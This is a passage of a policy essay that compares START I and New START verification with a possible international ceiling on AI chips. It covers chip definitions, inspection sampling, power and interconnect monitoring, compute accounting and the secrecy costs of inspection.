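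A long list of rules gives critics more violations to allege. When the Senate was considering New START, The Washington Times (2010) reported START I's unresolved questions as Russian violations, and Senator John McCain called Russia's compliance record "a matter of significant concern". The two governments made this worse by agreeing to keep the unresolved disputes confidential, according to The Moscow Times (2010), so outsiders couldn't see how minor they were. But supporters could answer that Russia had stayed within every central limit for 15 years, and the Senate approved New START that December.

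Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that cheating need not end an agreement. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, yet the treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated the INF Treaty. Egel and Vaynman recommend penalties that stop short of withdrawal, such as the "snapback" clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which let the other parties restore sanctions without leaving the deal. A ceiling suits such penalties better than a ban does, because the other side can raise its own total in proportion to the excess.

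### The definitions an AI agreement would argue about

AI hardware would produce many more disputes about definitions than missiles did, since a chip has no single agreed size.

| Measure | What the drafters must define | Two readings of the same equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | What one chip is | Nvidia's B200 has two processors in one package, so 1,000 could count as 1,000 or 2,000 |
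| Computing speed | The precision of the numbers | An H100 has a TPP of about 2,100 on 32-bit numbers and 15,800 on 16-bit ones |
| Memory bandwidth | Which memory counts | Nvidia's GH200 reads its fast memory at 4 terabytes a second, and the ordinary memory beside it at about 0.5 more |
| Interconnect bandwidth | One direction or both | An H100's links carry 450 gigabytes a second each way, or 900 in all |
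| Size of a cluster | What joins chips together | One building with 100 chips, rented to ten customers, could be one cluster or ten |
| Power | Peak or average, chips or building | 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts at most, and their building about 10 |

A single sentence can settle some of these ambiguities. American export officials take the highest TPP that a chip reaches at any precision, which removes the ambiguity about 32-bit numbers. New number formats can reopen the question. The B200 can work on 4-bit numbers in groups of 16 that share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits, counting its share of the factor. If inspectors multiply the chip's speed by 4, its TPP is 36,000, and if they multiply by 4.5, it is 40,500. A party with 4,400 B200s would exactly fill a ceiling of 158.4 million TPP if inspectors used 4. If they used 4.5, it would exceed the ceiling by 12.5%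 and have to retire about 490 chips. The United States was in a similar position in 2018, when its 800 launchers left no room for a disagreement about conversion.

Power is harder to define because each definition restricts something different. A cap on average monthly power would let a party run a large fleet at full power for one week and leave it idle for three. A cap on peak power would prevent that, but it would also count chips that rarely run. If drafters set a 7-megawatt ceiling based on the chips' rated power and inspectors then metered the whole building's power use, a party with 10,000 H100s could be 43% over the limit without buying any more chips.

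The definition of a cluster is the one most likely to cause a serious dispute, since a training limit may depend on it. If chips count as one cluster whenever a cable could connect them, most large cloud data centres are single clusters. If only active connections count, a cluster's boundaries may change between inspections, because engineers can reconfigure a network in software within minutes, much faster than anyone could move a missile launcher.

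Every measure would also need rules for when a chip starts and stops counting, and the older treaties show where the trouble would come:

- Manufacturers run new servers for days of testing before delivery, so the parties would need to decide whether a chip counts from the factory, from the test hall or from the customer's door. Russia's undeclared launchers raised the same problem.
- A country that makes chips will always have some awaiting export, as Belarus had tanks.
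- A government might transfer chips from a company to its army or police, as Armenia did with its vehicles, and the agreement would have to cover both.
- An owner might disable chips with a software lock, and the other side would ask, as Russia did about the B-52s, how it could be sure that nobody would undo the change.

These rules about status are much the same whether the agreement limits one measure or four. A second measure therefore requires fewer new definitions than the first, although power and interconnect bandwidth require difficult ones.

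A composite cap can also cause disputes if drafters set every ceiling at the total for 10,000 H100s. A party with exactly that fleet would be at every limit at once, so a disagreement about any one definition would turn into an accusation of cheating. Drafters could avoid this by making TPP the main ceiling and setting the others somewhat above the reference fleet's totals. Raising the power ceiling by 20% would let a party that bought H20s have 2.5 times the reference fleet's memory bandwidth instead of 2.1 times. With a ceiling on memory capacity instead of power, the same 20% would raise the bandwidth factor only from 1.0 to 1.2. Owners of ordinary fleets could then argue about how to measure memory without anyone being in breach.

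## What each added limit costs to verify

An agreed definition helps only if each side can check whether the other is complying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, which is a lower standard than certainty. START I and New START both had to meet it, but New START replaced a crude rule for counting warheads with an exact one, so inspectors had to look more closely at each missile.

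### Inspections under the two treaties

START I had 12 kinds of on-site inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Three were exhibitions, at which each side showed the other its missiles or bombers. Its yearly quotas allowed 28 short-notice visits in total. New START allowed 18 visits a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits, mostly to sites with only non-deployed ones.

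| Task | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Check the number and types of weapons at a site | 15 visits a year | Part of most of the 18 visits |
| Check the warheads on a missile | 10 visits a year | Part of the ten Type One visits |
| Check sites that have closed | 3 visits a year | Part of the eight Type Two visits |
| Look for secret assembly of mobile missiles | Part of the 15 visits | No separate visits |
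| Check mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40% of the bases involved | No separate visits |
| Count mobile missiles leaving the factory | Permanent monitors | 48 hours' notice of each missile |
| Put a unique identifier on each weapon | Mobile missiles only | All missiles and bombers |
| Receive data from test flights | All but 11 tests a year at most | Up to five tests a year |

Most of the START I procedures that were dropped had verified limits on mobile missiles. At the factories, every vehicle large enough to hold such a missile had to leave through one gate, past the other side's monitors. The treaty text, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, also confined road-mobile launchers to areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Up to seven times a year, either side could ask the other to display some of its mobile launchers or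 bombers for satellites. The owner then had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the launchers at least halfway out.

These procedures helped verify the sublimit on mobile missiles and the limit on spare ones. They also helped verify the main ceilings, because a hidden mobile missile would have counted towards those too. New START's negotiators kept mobile missiles under the ceilings but did without most of the special procedures. They had advantages that the negotiators of 1991 lacked, including, according to Pifer, better satellites and nearly 20 years of watching how Russia handled its mobile missiles.

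The test-flight data had mainly helped verify the throw-weight limit and the counting rule for new missiles. New START dropped both, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) concludes that verifying the treaty did not require the data.

New START's exact warhead count required more information than START I's rule. For a Trident missile that counted as eight warheads, START I inspectors only had to confirm that it carried no more than eight. Under New START, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried. On a Type One visit, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The two sides also had to report within five days whenever a missile entered or left its launcher, because each move changed the total.

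Checking one missile per visit can still reveal a large violation. Suppose a country has 500 deployed missiles and has put one undeclared warhead on 50 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 50 in the first year and an 88% chance within two years. Fifty extra warheads would equal about 3% of New START's warhead ceiling. If only five missiles carried an extra warhead, the chance in one year would be about 10%, but the violation would be one-tenth the size.

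Supporters of New START argued that it gave the Americans more inspections per Russian site than START I had. The number of sites had fallen from about 70, including those in other former Soviet republics, to 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites Admiral Mullen, then the senior American military officer, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per site. That is true only if each Type One visit, which combined two START I inspections, counts as two. If each visit counts once, the rate rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 per site.

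New START's shorter list of limits reduced the number of procedures, but its limit of 1,550 warheads was harder to verify, per warhead, than START I's limit of 6,000. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice with every hardware measure. They could assign each chip model a fixed value or measure what each chip is doing.

### Six measures of computing power

The table compares the work of inspectors for each measure. "Ready now" assumes that the inspectors can enter the building.

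| Measure | What an inspector must see | Can outsiders see it from a distance? | Can it change after installation? | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A sample of chips and their serial numbers | Roughly, at large sites | Only if chips move | Each site's location and size | Ready now |
| Computing speed (FLOP/s or TPP) | The chip's model | No | Not if the agreement counts the maximum | Little beyond the chip count | Ready now for known models |
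| Memory bandwidth | The exact version of the model | No | Not if the agreement counts the maximum | Little beyond the chip count | Ready now for known models |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Cables, switches and network settings | No | Yes, often | How the owner links its chips | Needs some engineering |
| Electric power | Meters, or the chips' rated power | Yes, above about 10 megawatts | Metered power changes constantly, rated power doesn't | When the site is busy | Ready now for rough estimates |
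| Training FLOP | Records of the work and evidence that they are true | No | Yes, constantly | Research plans, and possibly code and models | Years away |

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Chips could eventually confirm their location by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. For that, each chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract.

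Inspectors could check a data centre by opening a random sample of its servers. A data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If 1% of them did not match the owner's declaration, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number to open depends on the error rate they want to detect and hardly at all on the size of the site, so large data centres are not much harder to check than small ones.

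Finding undeclared sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The 16-H100 limit in the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues corresponds to about 16 kilowatts, roughly one six-hundredth of that threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, used public sources to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it.

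Those figures understate what governments could find, because Epoch looked only for large sites and had no help from intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that a full search is necessary only when an agreement begins, if inspectors then track every new chip from the factory. As an agreement's thresholds get lower, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of enforcement.

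Undeclared chips would be a problem for any hardware ceiling. They add to both a party's memory bandwidth and its computing speed, so inspectors must find them whichever one is limited. Adding a second ceiling does not make that search longer.

### What the chip's model reveals

Once inspectors know how many chips of each model a party owns, they can calculate its total computing speed and memory bandwidth by multiplication. Suppose the agreement sets each ceiling at the total for 10,000 H100s, and a party has three kinds of Nvidia chip.

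| Chips | Number | Total TPP (millions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Rated power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6,000 | 95.0 | 20,100 | 4.2 |
| H200 | 2,000 | 31.7 | 9,600 | 1.4 |
| H20 | 5,000 | 11.8 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **13,000** | **138.6** | **49,700** | **7.6** |
| **Ceiling** | **none** | **158.4** | **33,500** | **7.0** |

The party is 12.5% under the TPP ceiling, 48% over the memory bandwidth ceiling and 9% over the power ceiling. The inspectors needed one list of chips to check all three, and they would have needed almost the same list if the agreement had capped only TPP.

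The extra work comes from telling similar chips apart. An inspector enforcing a TPP ceiling could confuse an H100 with an H200 without affecting the total, but under a ceiling on memory bandwidth the same mistake would cause an error of 43%. A factory register of serial numbers would prevent most of these mistakes. The parties could also test a specimen of each model in a laboratory instead of relying on the maker's data sheet, much as the two nuclear powers exhibited each new type of missile. Chips that companies design for their own use are harder to verify, because their makers may publish few figures and a thorough test could reveal trade secrets.

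This method depends on counting each chip at its maximum, as START I did with missiles. An owner that runs its chips slowly to save electricity would object, as the Americans might have when START I's rules overcounted their warheads. Counting each chip's actual speed would be fairer, but software can change that speed, so inspectors would have to keep checking it. Accepting some overcounting is therefore the easier way to verify speed and memory bandwidth.

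### Wiring and power

Inspectors can add up the bandwidth of chips' links from data sheets as easily as they can add up memory bandwidth. But the total is a poor guide to whether the chips can train a large model together, because that depends on how their owner has connected them. Engineers can change those connections, so inspectors would have to return or leave instruments behind.

Scher and Thiergart favour a version of this limit that needs less access, in which each group of, for example, 128 chips has only a very slow link to anything outside it. The link would be fast enough to carry the words that users send and receive, but too slow for the data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the equipment, but not see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

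Training requires far more traffic in and out of a group of chips than serving a model does. An H100's arithmetic speed is enough to produce about 7,000 tokens a second from the model with 70 billion weights. If 128 chips all reached that rate, at four bytes per token, the group would send and receive about 3.6 megabytes a second. In ordinary training, groups would exchange a 16-bit correction for every weight, or 140 gigabytes, after each step. Over a link of that speed, one exchange would take nearly 11 hours, and a training run needs many thousands. The margin would be smaller for a service that handled video, which would need a faster link, and it would shrink as researchers found ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart list progress in that field among the main difficulties for verification.

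Power is the easiest measure for outsiders to estimate, and data centres already meter it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready for rough estimates, but says it cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, without further evidence. It also says no published study has measured the method's false-alarm rate. Small runs are also hard to notice. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is about 1.5% of the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect.

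A ceiling on the chips' rated power avoids these problems, because a chip's model determines its rated power. A ceiling on metered power would require continuous measurement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that engineers could add to existing equipment, and that could detect tampering and report readings remotely. Even without a power ceiling, the meters could help check the chip count. A site with 10,000 declared H100s should draw about 10 megawatts, so a steady draw of 14 megawatts would be a reason to visit the site.

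### Measuring work done

To verify that nobody has trained a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, inspectors have to know what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting. The chips' owner keeps a record of every job, inspectors check as many records as they can, and the owner then argues that too few unchecked hours remain for a forbidden training run.

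Suppose a site runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If inspectors verified 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 36,000 would allow about 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is too few for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> at that site in that month, but enough for a run of 10<sup>22</sup>, the size at which the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues requires monitoring. To rule out the smaller run, inspectors would have to verify 99.6% of the chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to verify the same 99.6% just to rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup>, because the site has a hundred times as many chips. Inspectors would also have to add up the unchecked chip-hours across all the party's sites and over more than one month.

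Inspectors have several ways to check the records, and none is ready for use between rivals:

- **Recognising training from outside.** Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings. Even there, if 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would flag 95 correctly and 495 wrongly.
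- **Repeating part of the work.** Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results. They would need the owner's code and data, so both sides would have to trust the data centre where the reruns took place. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order.
- **Counting inside the chip.** The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Nvidia built them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest of the options against a determined opponent. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips, so five and a half to eight years in all.
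- **Adding a secure processor beside the chip.** This device would watch the chip's activity and report only whether the chip had followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The measures therefore differ in how often inspectors must check them. After a party has declared its chips, each extra ceiling on speed, memory or rated power requires a few definitions and some care in identifying chip models. Limits on interconnect, metered power and training FLOP require instruments or repeated visits, and a training FLOP limit also requires inspectors to learn something about the computation being run. A composite cap on speed and memory would thus be much easier to verify than a single limit on training FLOP, although the single limit looks simpler.

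### Assurance and secrecy

START I's factory monitors were a greater spying risk than its inspectors because they spent more time in the country and moved around more freely, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could therefore reject a proposed monitor for any reason, but could reject a proposed inspector only on specific grounds, such as a criminal conviction. The AI measures that need permanent monitoring would raise the same concern about spying.

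"Proving the Negative", an essay published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, argues that AI makes this problem worse as monitoring improves. Its test case is a US–Chinese agreement to declare all training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored. A monitor checking these declarations might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and details of the work, which could reveal how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

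The parties could limit what the monitor receives, but some uncertainty would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand more access. Better AI analysis would not end this cycle, because it would help the monitor catch violations but also let it infer more from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government would also have to consider what future software might extract from data its rival has stored.

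The essay's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitor collected, kept and passed on, and that the system should separate proof of compliance from everything else. By the essay's own account, whether this can work against a national intelligence service is conjecture. The covers over START I warheads were an early filter, and the dispute about the large Russian covers shows that a filter can hide the number of warheads along with the information it is meant to protect.

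The argument is strongest for limits on training runs, the case the essay examines. An inspector who reads serial numbers learns much less than one who checks workloads, but even a list of chips shows a country's total computing power and, if the inspector has to visit them, their locations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such basic information can leak other strategic secrets. Its remote power and bandwidth monitors are useful here because they cannot reveal what a chip is computing, though their readings over time would still show when a site was busy.

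The most detailed case for optimism comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from 2025. They deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing power far more capable.
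- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Under these conditions, they still found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. They judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to process sensitive records without revealing them. They were less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expected governments to resist detailed inspection. They also found that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

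Their assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy but optimistic about politics, because they assume "serious effort." Scher and Thiergart make a similar political assumption, and say that most of the methods they survey need years of research. Specialists also disagree about the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

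That disagreement matters most for limits on use. Harack and colleagues' "not yet" applies to rules about computation, so an agreement that capped only the chips a party owned would not have to wait for the new hardware. Governments would still have to agree to let foreign inspectors into data centres that also do military work.
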